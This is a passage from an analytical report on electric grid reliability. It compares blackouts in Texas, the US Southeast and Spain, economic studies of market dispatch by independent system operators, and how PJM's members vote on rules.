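| Spain, April 2025 | More than 2,500 MW in 78 seconds, then everything | 25,638 MW (all load) | Up to 16 hours |
| Portugal, April 2025 | Everything, after the losses in Spain | 5,900 MW (all load) | Up to 12 hours |
| PJM, January 2026 | 18,000 to 19,000 MW on average | None | None |

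Some of these figures are averages and others are peaks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the amount of generation lost clearly doesn't determine the result. Texas kept most of its grid running after losing the equivalent of nearly half its record winter demand, while Spain's whole grid went dark after first losses less than a tenth as large.

### Texas, February 2021

ERCOT, the independent operator for most of Texas, told owners of power plants and transmission lines on 8 February to prepare for extreme cold. The worst of the cold arrived on the night of 14 February. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts at 20:00, and after midnight plants began to fail faster than ERCOT could replace their output.

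The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, reconstructs the next two hours. ERCOT declared an energy emergency at 00:15 and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use. At 01:20 it ordered utilities to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of other customers' demand. It then ordered another 1,000, but frequency kept falling. Relays on many Texas generators disconnect them if frequency stays below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. That would have removed about 17,000 megawatts of generation and could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. By about 02:00 dispatchers had raised the cuts to more than 10,000 megawatts. Frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz and rose back above 59.4 after a little over four minutes.

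FERC and NERC concluded that ERCOT had used its emergency powers correctly. But the plants stayed broken, and the cuts grew to 20,000 megawatts by the next evening. Utilities struggled to rotate the outages because they had few circuits left to swap. At times they were cutting as much as 28 percent of demand, and they had to reserve circuits carrying another 25 percent for the automatic relays to disconnect. Many of the remaining circuits served critical customers. As a result, some homes had no power for four days.

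More than 4.5 million people lost power in freezing weather. FERC and NERC cite a count of at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The state's health department later raised the count to 246. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

The inquiry counted 4,124 breakdowns, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of them, and fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas, caused 31 percent. Another 21 percent were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell. Gas-fired units made up 58 percent of the units affected, though wind turbines failed too. In 81 percent of the freeze-related failures, the temperature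 was above the minimum that the owner had said the unit could withstand. Twenty-six units in ERCOT's area had no winter plan, although FERC and NERC had recommended winter preparations after a similar freeze in 2011.

Like PJM, ERCOT could not make owners winterise their plants, and it had even less influence over gas wells. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell below half its January average as wells and processing plants froze or lost power. ERCOT did control its own planning, but it had underestimated the danger. Its most severe scenario for that winter assumed peak demand of about 67,000 megawatts, with about 14,000 megawatts of plants out of service.

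Load shedding probably worsened the gas shortage. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were missing from the utilities' lists of critical customers. Some sites lost power and stopped sending gas to the plants that ERCOT was trying to keep running. FERC and NERC could not work out how much of the lost gas supply was due to load shedding, because ice was bringing down power lines at the same time.

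The same cold hit the Southwest Power Pool and the southern part of MISO, but they had to cut off far fewer customers because they could import power from the east, where the weather was milder. Transfers into MISO peaked at nearly 13,000 megawatts. ERCOT, whose grid is almost separate from the others, could import only just over 1,000. But MISO eventually ran out of transmission capacity too. On 16 February it asked its neighbours to let it move 3,700 megawatts south instead of the usual 3,000. They studied the request for 20 minutes and refused because their own lines would have overloaded. Half an hour later MISO cut off 700 megawatts of customer demand.

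### TVA, Duke and PJM in Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott arrived just before Christmas 2022. Across the Eastern Interconnection, 90,500 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly out of service at once, and utilities in the Southeast cut off 5,400 megawatts of customer demand, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. The utilities that ordered these cuts all ran their own plants and lines, and no independent operator had to shed load.

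The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, generates and transmits power for local distributors in Tennessee and parts of six other states. On 23 December its demand reached 33,425 megawatts, then a winter record, and it lost more than 6,000 megawatts of generation, including both units of its Cumberland coal plant, where instruments froze. TVA ordered rolling blackouts for the first time. It told its distributors to cut 5 percent of their load for about two hours that day, and up to 10 percent for more than five hours the next morning.

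Duke Energy, the main integrated utility in the Carolinas, cut about 2,000 megawatts of customer demand on the morning of 24 December. It had underestimated demand and lost several plants overnight, and some of the power it had bought from neighbours did not arrive. The software that should have rotated the cuts then failed. Staff had to restore circuits by hand, so some customers went without power for longer than Duke had intended.

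PJM got through the same morning without cutting anyone off, even though about 46,000 megawatts of its members' plants had broken down. It called on demand response, asked the public to save power and warned utilities that it might lower the voltage. PJM had underestimated demand for 23 December, which reached about 135,000 megawatts, some 8,000 more than forecast. Plant owners also gave its dispatchers less than an hour's notice of most breakdowns, or none at all.

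On these figures, PJM lost generation equal to about 34 percent of its peak demand, compared with 18 percent for TVA. But PJM started with much more to spare, so these figures alone don't show that the independent operator coordinated better. The region had more than 180,000 megawatts of plants, at least a third more than the storm's peak demand, because PJM had bought more capacity than its target at auction for years. Its demand was also about 8,000 megawatts below its winter record, while TVA's set a new one.

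Power trades complicate the comparison further. PJM sold power to its southern neighbours for much of the storm but cut some of these sales when it ran short. This benefited PJM's own customers, but TVA and Duke lost supplies just when they needed them. PJM was also large enough that a plant in Illinois could help cover a breakdown in New Jersey, whereas TVA and Duke had to negotiate purchases once all their own available plants were running.

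Not all integrated utilities fared badly. Southern Company in Georgia did not cut off any customers. In Kentucky, LG&E/KU, which had left MISO in 2006, cut off about 300 megawatts of customers when low pressure on a gas pipeline reduced the output of its plants. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation into the root causes. Elliott is good evidence that large regions and ample reserves help, and an operator makes reserves easier to share. But it provides little evidence on whether PJM's dispatchers were better than TVA's.

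FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found the same kinds of problems in regions with and without independent system operators. Frozen equipment, mechanical and electrical faults, and fuel shortages caused nearly all the generator failures, and gas-fired units made up the largest share of the units that failed.

### How Spain lost control of its voltage

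The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was caused by a voltage problem. The day was mild and sunny, and Spain had enough power to export about 5,000 megawatts. Voltage has to stay within a range at every point on the grid. If it rises too far, it can damage equipment, so plants and transformers disconnect to prevent this.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, measured in megavars. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Cleveland needed plants to supply it in 2003. Spain needed plants to absorb it, because lightly loaded lines produce it themselves. The net amount that a line produces is roughly

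Q = BV² − XI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. If less power flows, I falls and Q rises. The extra reactive power pushes up V, which raises Q again.

Conventional power stations can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. Under the rules then in force, Spain's wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it produces. If solar plants lower their output by 500 megawatts, they absorb about 100 fewer megavars, and the voltage rises.

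Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final European investigation of the collapse. Shortly after noon, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes, each lasting a few minutes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Both measures lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.

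At 12:32:00 the voltage started rising again. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and small rooftop solar systems began to disconnect. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, which disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz producing another 727 megawatts disconnected, followed by plants producing 928 megawatts across several provinces. Every plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 and lost their last connection to France five seconds later.

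Spain's and Portugal's automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed to correct low frequency, and disconnecting customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded. Many commentators blamed the high share of solar and wind power, whose inverters lack the spinning mass that slows a fall in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, published by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the investigators' finding that even "significantly higher inertia" would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. According to their simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

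### Red Eléctrica against the generators

Red Eléctrica operates Spain's grid and, unlike PJM, also owns the transmission lines. It and the generating companies have blamed each other since the blackout. In its own account of the incident, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that conventional plants had failed to provide the voltage control the rules required, and that other plants had disconnected when they should have stayed on. An association of large utilities, aelēc, commissioned a rival study from the consultants Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC. Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025) reports that the study blamed Red Eléctrica for keeping too little voltage control in reserve and managing the lines poorly.

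The generators' case rests partly on a decision Red Eléctrica made on the evening of 27 April. According to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control voltage on 28 April. One became unavailable that evening, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the next day. But the committee also faulted the plants that did run. Balkan Green Energy News reported the committee's finding that some plants disconnected before the voltage on the main network had passed the legal threshold.

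ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, supports part of each side's case. Conventional generators were supposed to absorb the required amount of reactive power at least 75 percent of the time. Several large ones fell short, but the rules imposed no financial consequence. The rules also didn't specify how quickly a generator had to respond when voltage changed. Many plants had set their protection systems to trip too early or too fast.

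Red Eléctrica's own shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some when voltage dipped during the earlier swings, and had no time to reconnect them. Spain's safety margin was also very small. It allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Portugal kept its 400-kilovolt network below 420.

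The panel refused to assign liability. Its members came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, including Spain's, and none came from a generating company. This is a reason to be cautious about what the panel left out, although two experts from Austria and Hungary led it and it criticised operators, generators and regulators.

The Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 against power plants in April 2026, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). It opened more the following week, but said that the alleged breaches alone did not show who had caused the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) denied any breach and accused the regulator of a conflict of interest. CNMC has since cut the company's incentive pay for 2025 by 84 percent, according to Leal's *La CNMC recorta un 84% los incentivos a Red Eléctrica*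 (2026). By early December it had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches. It had classed three cases as very serious, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the generator Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

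CNMC also criticised how Red Eléctrica restored power. Engineers restart a grid after a blackout from a few "black-start" plants that need no outside supply, first restoring power to small separate areas around them. Several of these attempts failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that CNMC wants the operator to have more control over these plants, and that no one had fully tested the restoration process.

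### Neglected equipment and poor coordination

Neglected equipment caused most of the harm in Texas. Once plants totaling 34,000 megawatts had failed, no dispatcher could have served everyone, and ERCOT had to cut off some customers or lose the grid.

Separate ownership explains only part of this neglect. TVA owned its plants, ran its grid and bore the consequences of a blackout, so its managers had good reason to protect Cumberland's instruments, but the instruments still froze. PJM relied on financial penalties and did no better at keeping plants running. Owners had faced the threat of these penalties for years, yet almost a quarter of the fleet broke down during Elliott. PJM charged owners about $1.8 billion for failing to deliver, an amount later reduced by nearly a third in a settlement.

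Coordination failures added to the damage. In Texas, ERCOT, the utilities and the gas companies each lacked information that would have let them keep the power on at gas sites. During Winter Storm Elliott, operators and utilities underestimated demand, and PJM learned of generator breakdowns too late to call on plants that take longer to start.

In Spain, the main failure was in coordination. Much of the equipment needed to hold down the voltage already existed, including unused shunt reactors, conventional plants that could have absorbed more reactive power, and solar plants whose inverters could have responded to voltage if the rules had allowed it. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before the blackout and that plants had often disconnected as a result. Fixing this required action from Red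 Eléctrica, the generators and the regulator. A single owner might have fixed it sooner, but so could an operator with a clear rule and a penalty to enforce it.

Spain changed its rules in June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage. By October, Red Eléctrica had received 168 applications, 125 of them from renewable plants whose output depends on the weather. Only 24 of those were ready to begin tests.

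### Winter rules after Texas and Elliott

After the freeze of 2011, American regulators FERC and NERC recommended but did not require that owners prepare their plants for winter, and NERC's regional bodies held workshops every year to remind them. In August 2021, FERC approved the first binding requirement that plants have a cold-weather plan, but it did not take effect until April 2023, after Winter Storm Elliott.

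FERC then approved the first version of a stricter standard, EOP-012, in February 2023, but found it ambiguous about which plants it covered and too open-ended about deadlines. FERC ordered changes to the second version as well. The third took effect in October 2025 and covers 1,314 plant owners.

Each owner has to work out an "extreme cold weather temperature" for its plant, which is the temperature that only 0.2 percent of hours between December and February have fallen below since 2000. Those months have about 2,160 hours, so the temperature drops below the threshold for about four hours a year on average. Plants that open from October 2027 must be able to run at that temperature from their first day. Owners of existing plants get up to 24 months to repair freeze protection they already have and up to 48 months to install more.

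The threshold offers only limited protection in a severe storm. During Elliott, the temperature in Knoxville, in TVA's territory, was below the local threshold for about five hours, rose slightly, and then was below it for another 20 hours. Brad Burns, an engineer at EPRI, therefore told owners to treat the threshold as a minimum and prepare for longer, colder spells.

Another new standard requires utilities to protect critical gas facilities when they shed load. Texas also passed a law in June 2021 that set up a committee to map the gas sites that power plants depend on and allowed the state to inspect plants. By October 2025 ERCOT had made 4,079 inspections, 2,646 of them at power plants and batteries and the rest at transmission sites. The inspections let ERCOT see conditions inside power plants that most operators can't. It reports that outages stayed between about 8,000 and 10,000 megawatts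 in three later storms, compared with more than 30,000 in 2021, though none of the later storms was as severe.

### January 2026

Winter Storm Fern tested the new rules across much of the eastern and central US from late January 2026. No operator ordered load shedding, according to testimony by NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026). In Texas, ERCOT did not even declare an energy emergency (ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026)). PJM's demand peaked at 140,049 megawatts, about 5,000 more than during Elliott, but its outages averaged less than half of their 46,000-megawatt peak in that storm. TVA and Duke, which had cut off customers in 2022, did not have to do so this time. Between the two storms, TVA had added insulation, heating cables, permanent enclosures and panels that warn staff when a heating circuit fails.

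That improvement came without any change in who owned the plants or ran the grid, which suggests that better-prepared equipment made much of the difference. FERC, which reviewed the winter jointly with NERC, partly credited the new standards, earlier commitments by generators and better awareness of grid conditions.

However, Fern could have been a harder test. PJM found that temperatures were higher than forecast and that closed schools and offices reduced demand, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). The Department of Energy also issued 20 emergency orders. One let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Operators still declared 26 energy emergencies, two at the highest level, and Robb called the storm a near miss.

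Plants also continued to fail. In testimony to the same congressional committee, the consultant Goggin (2026) calculated that 12 percent of gas capacity and 18 percent of coal capacity in PJM was out of service at peak demand. In the Southwest Power Pool, the figure for gas was 25 percent.

Many people lost power during Winter Storm Fern because ice and trees brought down lines, damage that no dispatcher could have prevented. S&P Global reported that at one stage TVA had 17 delivery points out of service, affecting 12 of its 153 local power companies, and that Duke had restored power to more than 131,000 customers.

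Gas supply remains the largest gap in the winter rules. NERC's standards apply to power companies, and freeze protection at gas wells and processing plants is still voluntary in most of North America. For several days in late January, all gas-fired generation in New England depended on scheduled deliveries of liquefied natural gas.

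## Do system operators coordinate better than integrated utilities did?

Several economists have compared ordinary operations in the same areas before and after a central market took over dispatch, and found that electricity became a few percent cheaper to produce. The evidence on reliability is much weaker. Performance during storms and blackouts alone isn't enough to judge coordination. PJM, for instance, did better than TVA and Duke in December 2022, but largely because it had more spare capacity.

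### PJM's expansion in 2004

On 1 October 2004, nineteen Midwestern firms, including seven subsidiaries of AEP, joined PJM. Until then they had sold power through separate deals with individual buyers. Mansur and White (2008), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, used the switch as a natural experiment, because the firms, plants and lines stayed the same and only the way of arranging trade changed.

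They compared the six months before the switch with the six months after. Scheduled deliveries from the Midwest to the older part of PJM tripled from 35 million to 105 million kilowatt-hours a day. The price gap between the two areas narrowed by 35 to 49 percent during the day and 37 to 81 percent at night, depending on the locations compared. Plant records fit this pattern. Six large units whose owners had just joined produced 22 percent more at night than in the previous six months, whereas their output had barely changed over the same months a year earlier.

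Traders had missed these deals because the spare capacity on a line depends on how much everyone else is producing. Mansur and White illustrate this with three places, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by lines with the same electrical characteristics. Power costs $5 per megawatt-hour to produce at A, $15 at B and $16 at C, and B's customers need 900 megawatts. The line between A and C can carry 100 megawatts, and the other two can carry 500 each.

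A third of the power A sends to B travels through C, so A can deliver only 300 megawatts before the line between A and C is full. Each megawatt-hour from A saves $10, or $3,000 an hour in total. B has no obvious reason to buy from C, whose power costs $1 a megawatt-hour more than B's own. But a third of C's power would reach B through A, offsetting A's flow toward C. If C produces 300 megawatts, A can send 600, and the saving rises to 600 × $10 − 300 × $1 = $5,700 an hour.

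A buyer looking for such a combination on a real network might need to know the output and costs of thousands of plants, which their owners kept secret. A buyer that signed the loss-making contract with C first could also be stuck with it if the lines filled up before the buyer completed the deal with A. PJM avoids both problems by using software to evaluate all the offers at once. An integrated utility could do the same with its own plants, but not with its neighbours'.

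Mansur and White estimate the gain at $162 million to $181 million a year, compared with about $40 million in one-time costs. They also estimate that the old system had captured only about 45 percent of the savings from trade that the region achieved after the switch.

The timing supports Mansur and White's case. The firms joined because of an unrelated merger settlement reached about five years earlier, so they probably hadn't picked a moment when trade was about to grow anyway. But fuel prices rose that winter, and in Mansur and White's model, costs, weather and demand explain perhaps a quarter of the narrowing at night. Their dollar figures also depend on estimated supply curves, and the $40 million covers setting up the expansion but not running it.

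### Sixty control areas

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, extended the comparison to most of the country, using hourly data on nearly every US generating unit. Of the 98 control areas he followed from 1999 to 2012, 60 switched to market dispatch, in 15 separate steps. He measured how costs changed in areas that switched and subtracted the change over the same period in areas that hadn't. This "difference-in-differences" method removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a recession.

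An area that starts importing power burns less fuel, but another area burns more, so comparing fuel bills would exaggerate the savings. Cicala therefore measured two things that he could calculate for each area separately. The first is out-of-merit cost, the extra expense of running a costly plant while a cheaper one stands idle. If an area produces Q megawatts,

O(Q) = C(Q) − C*(Q)

where C(Q) is what it actually spends and C*(Q) is what the cheapest Q megawatts of its plants would cost. Suppose an area has three 100-megawatt plants that cost $20, $30 and $60 per megawatt-hour to run, and it produces 200 megawatts. The two cheapest plants would cost $5,000 an hour. If it runs the first and third instead, it spends $8,000, and its out-of-merit cost is $3,000. Some of this expense is unavoidable, since plants need repairs and lines fill up, so Cicala studied how it changed.

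The second measure is the gain from trade. If the area's customers use L megawatts,

G = C*(L) − C*(Q) + c(Q) × (Q − L)

where c(Q) is the hourly cost of the last megawatt when the area uses its cheapest plants first. Suppose customers in the same area use 300 megawatts, and it imports 100 of them. It avoids running the $60 plant, which would cost $6,000 an hour, and the formula values the imports at $30 each, or $3,000. The gain is the remaining $3,000.

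Over the first two years, market dispatch increased the amount of power traded by 25 percent and the gains from trade by 55 percent, and cut out-of-merit costs by 16 percent. Cicala calculates that production costs fell by about 5 percent, or $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A simple comparison of spending would have put the drop at 8 percent. Areas next to the new markets showed no significant change in costs from trade or out-of-merit production, so the savings don't seem to have come at their expense.

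The results varied by region. California's market opened too early for Cicala to include it in this comparison.

| Market | Power traded | Out-of-merit costs |
|---|---|---|
| New England | +152% | −14% |
| PJM | +48% | −27% |
| MISO | +30% | −11% |
| Southwest Power Pool | +10% | −15% |
| New York | No clear change | −30% |
| Texas | No clear change | No clear change |

Texas may differ because its early market left most trades to the companies. The state moved to a central auction in December 2010. Brehm and Zhang (2019) found in *The Efficiency and Environmental Impacts of Market Organization* that low-cost generators then displaced high-cost ones, saving about $59 million a year.

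MISO also changed in two stages. It first managed the grid, and from 2005 it ran a central market that dispatched the plants as well. Reitzes (2009), in an analysis for the consultancy Brattle, estimated that the first stage cut production costs by 1.35 percent and the second by another 2.61 percent, so most of the saving came after the market began.

Cicala found the largest effects in mild months, when owners usually repair their plants. He thinks utilities had been replacing those plants' output with power from their own expensive units when a neighbour could have supplied it more cheaply. If so, the utilities coordinated maintenance and dispatch well enough to maintain supply, but often at unnecessary expense.

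The study follows each area for only two years after the switch and doesn't measure whether markets led to better investment. Cicala treats each month in each control area as separate evidence. He notes that if only the 98 areas count as independent, the margins of error roughly double, though the main results would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The areas that joined may also have had more to gain than those that stayed out, so Georgia might not save 5 percent by joining a market.

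### What integration saves

These findings seem to conflict with the studies that favour integrated utilities, including eleven of the twelve in the review that Pollitt cited in 2007. Such studies generally compare the costs of utilities that both generate and deliver power with those of more specialised firms. In *Vertical economies in electric power*, Kwoka (2002) used data from 1989 and found substantial savings from integration. He also examined how far power pools could substitute for integration. His findings on pools apply only partly to today's operators, because most pool members in 1989 were integrated utilities.

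In 2012 the economist Roland Meyer reviewed this literature and published his own estimates, using American data from 2001 to 2008. He found that separating generation from networks and retailing would raise costs by 19 to 26 percent, while separating only transmission would raise them by about 4 percent. His results suggest that most of the added cost comes from separating parts of the business other than transmission.

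Some of the savings from integration have little to do with running a grid. A company that owns both power plants and a retail business is less exposed to price swings, because high prices that hurt one side help the other. Meade (2021), in *Review of the Economics Literature*, discusses risk management alongside better investment and a weaker incentive to exploit market power.

Both groups of studies can be right because they measure different costs. Cicala counted mainly the fuel and emissions costs of existing plants, whereas the integration studies also include expenses such as staff and equipment. He also studied a change in dispatch, and many of the utilities involved never split up. More than half of the areas that adopted market dispatch kept their traditional utility regulation, including most of MISO and all of the Southwest Power Pool. Most sales of power plants were complete by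 2001, but the median area didn't switch to market dispatch until 2005.

Suppose an integrated utility spends $1 billion a year, including $400 million on fuel. Joining a market might save it 5 percent of the fuel bill, or $20 million. By Meyer's estimate, giving up its transmission business would cost it about 4 percent of its total spending, or $40 million. A utility that joins MISO but keeps its plants and lines gets the fuel savings and may avoid much of the cost of separation.

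The dispatch savings therefore come mainly from coordinating across the old utilities' borders and don't require breaking up the companies. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Market failures vs. regulatory shortcomings* (2022), Cicala emphasised the value of "integrating these separate utilities in a common marketplace". An independent operator makes this easier because utilities can give it cost information that they would not give a rival.

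Breaking up utilities has itself had mixed results. Studies that Cicala cites found that state-led restructuring reduced power plants' labour and fuel costs by 5 to 15 percent. But it left some utilities with little except their local wires. Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt (2008), in *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution*, followed 73 of these networks from 1994 to 2003 and concluded that forced sales of power plants had made them less efficient, a loss that Cicala's fuel data would not show.

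### What operators cost to run

Operators' budgets are smaller than the savings. Americans used nearly 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2012, and markets dispatched about 60 percent of the country's generating capacity. At Anaya and Pollitt's figure of around 50 cents per megawatt-hour, operators' fees for that share would total about $1.2 billion a year, compared with Cicala's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion in savings. The comparison is rough because the fees also pay for planning and reliability work, and because utilities had spent money on their own control rooms.

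Anaya and Pollitt are more concerned about what operators spend on reserves and other services they buy from power plants. American operators generally have to get their own budgets approved each year, but regulators pay relatively little attention to spending on these services and leave much of the monitoring to market participants. Regulators also can't easily judge one operator by another's costs, because operators differ in size, duties and local conditions.

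In September 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FERC believed system operators brought benefits but had neither tested this with data nor developed a full set of standard measures. Mansur and White's draft is dated the following month. FERC later agreed on common measures with the operators and reported the results to Congress in 2011.

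### Have blackouts become rarer?

Using NERC's records, Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found in *Large blackouts in North America* (2009) that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. That period includes about a decade before the first independent operators and several years after, so operators brought no obvious improvement. But the period ends before reliability standards became binding, and the national count combines regions with and without operators.

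Hines, Apt and Talukdar also confirmed that the sizes of blackouts follow a power law. The chance that a blackout exceeds size s is roughly proportional to s^(−α), where α is a constant estimated from the data. If α were 1, a blackout ten times as large would be only ten times as rare. Over the long run, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts would then cut off as much load as those of 10,000 to 100,000. With a distribution like this, a few enormous blackouts can account for most of the load lost, so a region may look safe for 30 years and then lose more load in an afternoon than in all its earlier blackouts combined.

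NERC's recent annual reviews show that transmission has improved while power plants have become less reliable. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* reports that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. The 2026 review, which covers 2025, found that the grid "continues to deliver reliable electric service", as quoted in the Independence Institute's *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*. But according to Utility Dive, unplanned failures made 9.2 percent of generation unavailable in 2025, a share that had rarely exceeded 8 percent in the past. Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants were mainly responsible, and NERC warned that the failures were reducing the reserves available to dispatchers.

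These national figures don't show whether system operators help. They combine states that have a system operator, such as Pennsylvania, with states where integrated utilities still run the grid, such as Georgia. More plant failures could also make dispatchers' work harder even if their coordination were improving.

### Why the effect on reliability is hard to measure

Neither Cicala nor Mansur and White measured reliability. A researcher could try to use the same staggered switches to study blackouts, but would have far less data, because fuel costs can be observed every hour while a region may go decades without a large blackout.

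Suppose seven regions without operators each have a large blackout once every 20 years on average, and operators halve that rate in seven otherwise identical regions. Over 20 years, the expected totals would be 7 large blackouts without operators and 3.5 with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 66 years of records to have even a 50 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

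Utilities differ in ways that affect both their reliability and whether they join a system operator. Since membership was mostly voluntary, a utility with plenty of its own plants might see little reason to join, while one with good connections to its neighbours might see more. If the second then had fewer blackouts, the operator might have prevented them, or the connections might have done so anyway. Mansur and White partly avoided this problem because the firms they studied joined as a result of a merger settlement, but that single expansion could not provide enough blackouts for a comparison.

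Half of Cicala's switches had taken place by 2005, and binding reliability standards arrived in 2007, so a fall in blackouts after that could come from better standards, more experienced operators, or both. Because the standards applied across the country, comparing regions would remove some of their effect, but only if they helped every region equally.

Blackouts also spread between the areas a researcher would want to compare. Counting the 2003 blackout against New York's operator would blame it for mistakes made in Ohio, but blaming only FirstEnergy would ignore whether New York could have done more to protect itself. Cicala could check whether a new market affected its neighbours' costs, but a comparison of reliability can't treat areas as independent when a failure in one can black out the next.

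Researchers might get a better answer by studying problems that occur more often than blackouts. They could compare how often each area fell out of compliance with the N-1 rule, how long it took to recover, and how accurately it forecast demand. Operators and utilities would need to record this data in the same way, and researchers would still have to show that fewer violations led to fewer blackouts. Better data on power plants would also help separate poor coordination from poor maintenance. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC's 2026 review recommended developing specific, measurable indicators of generators' reliability.

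## Who controls the system operators?

Electricity companies give a system operator cost information that they would hide from a rival, so they have to trust the operator to treat everyone alike. Yet they also pay its fees and can gain or lose millions of dollars when it changes a rule. Most American operators have boards that are independent of the industry, but companies vote on many of the rules.

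### Keeping the operator independent

In Order 888, FERC said that an independent system operator and its staff should have no financial interest in market participants, the companies that trade in the operator's markets. A dispatcher who owned shares in a power company would have a reason to run that company's plants first. FERC gave staff about six months to cut such ties. In Order 2000, FERC kept this test for regional organisations, and Welton (2021), in *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era*, notes that FERC's definition covers personal as well as financial interests.

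Nine people who meet this test sit on PJM's board. A committee of industry representatives and sitting board members nominates candidates. PJM's members then vote on them, so the industry elects the board, though the test prevents it from choosing its own executives.

Control of a system operator also depends heavily on who holds the right to file rule changes with FERC. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a holder of filing rights can propose a new rule, and FERC must accept it if it is just and reasonable, even if FERC can think of a better one. Anyone else must use section 206 and first prove that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable. PJM's members hold the filing rights for the energy and reserve markets, and its board holds them for the capacity market. Transmission owners kept their own filing rights. FERC tried to make them give these up, but a federal appeals court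 ruled against it in 2002.

FERC also requires each operator to have a market monitor, which looks for companies manipulating prices and recommends better rules. In 2007 the head of PJM's monitoring unit, then part of its staff, told FERC that managers had interfered with the unit's work. After a settlement, a separate company, Monitoring Analytics, took over the job the following year. The monitor can report a company to FERC but can't change PJM's rules. According to research that Welton cites, PJM adopted fewer than half of the recommendations its monitor made between 1999 and 2015.

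### How PJM's members vote

Most changes begin as ideas in a subcommittee or in talks with PJM's staff. State regulators can suggest one, but a guide from the Pennsylvania House (2025) explains that only a member or a PJM leader can start the formal process, by submitting a "problem statement". Proposals that survive the lower committees reach the Members Committee. PJM's *Operating Agreement Revisions for MC Resolutions Proposal* (2021) contains the rules for counting votes there:

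1. Each member belongs to one of five sectors: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, end-use customers, or other suppliers, a mixed group that includes traders and banks.
2. Each member casts one vote within its sector. Absences and abstentions don't count.
3. Each sector has one vote in total, which PJM splits in proportion to the members' votes for and against.
4. PJM adds up the five "yes" shares. A proposal passes if the total is more than 0.667 × 5, or 3.335. A candidate for the board needs only more than 2.5.

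Suppose the members vote on a rule that would lower capacity prices:

| Sector | Yes | No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use customers | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Electric distributors | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Other suppliers | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Generation owners | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Transmission owners | 2 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Total | 156 | 36 | 3.27 |

The proposal fails, although 81 percent of voters support it. Most of the opposition comes from two sectors with 32 voters between them. If one more transmission owner voted yes, the total would rise to 3.35 and the proposal would pass. Two sectors that vote unanimously against a proposal can always block it, because the other three can contribute at most 3 to the total.

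Without these weights, the other suppliers could decide almost everything. *Can capacity markets be designed by democracy* (Yoo and Blumsack, 2018) reports that they made up 67 percent of PJM's members, while transmission owners made up 3 percent. But the weights also make it valuable to belong to a small sector. In the example, a transmission owner's vote counts about eight times as much as a vote from one of the other suppliers. A company that qualifies for several sectors must choose the one that best represents its interests, according to PJM's *Membership & Sector Selection*. Some members have chosen badly or tactically, and PJM (2022) reported that it had made 14 of them switch in three years.

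### Six proposals and no decision

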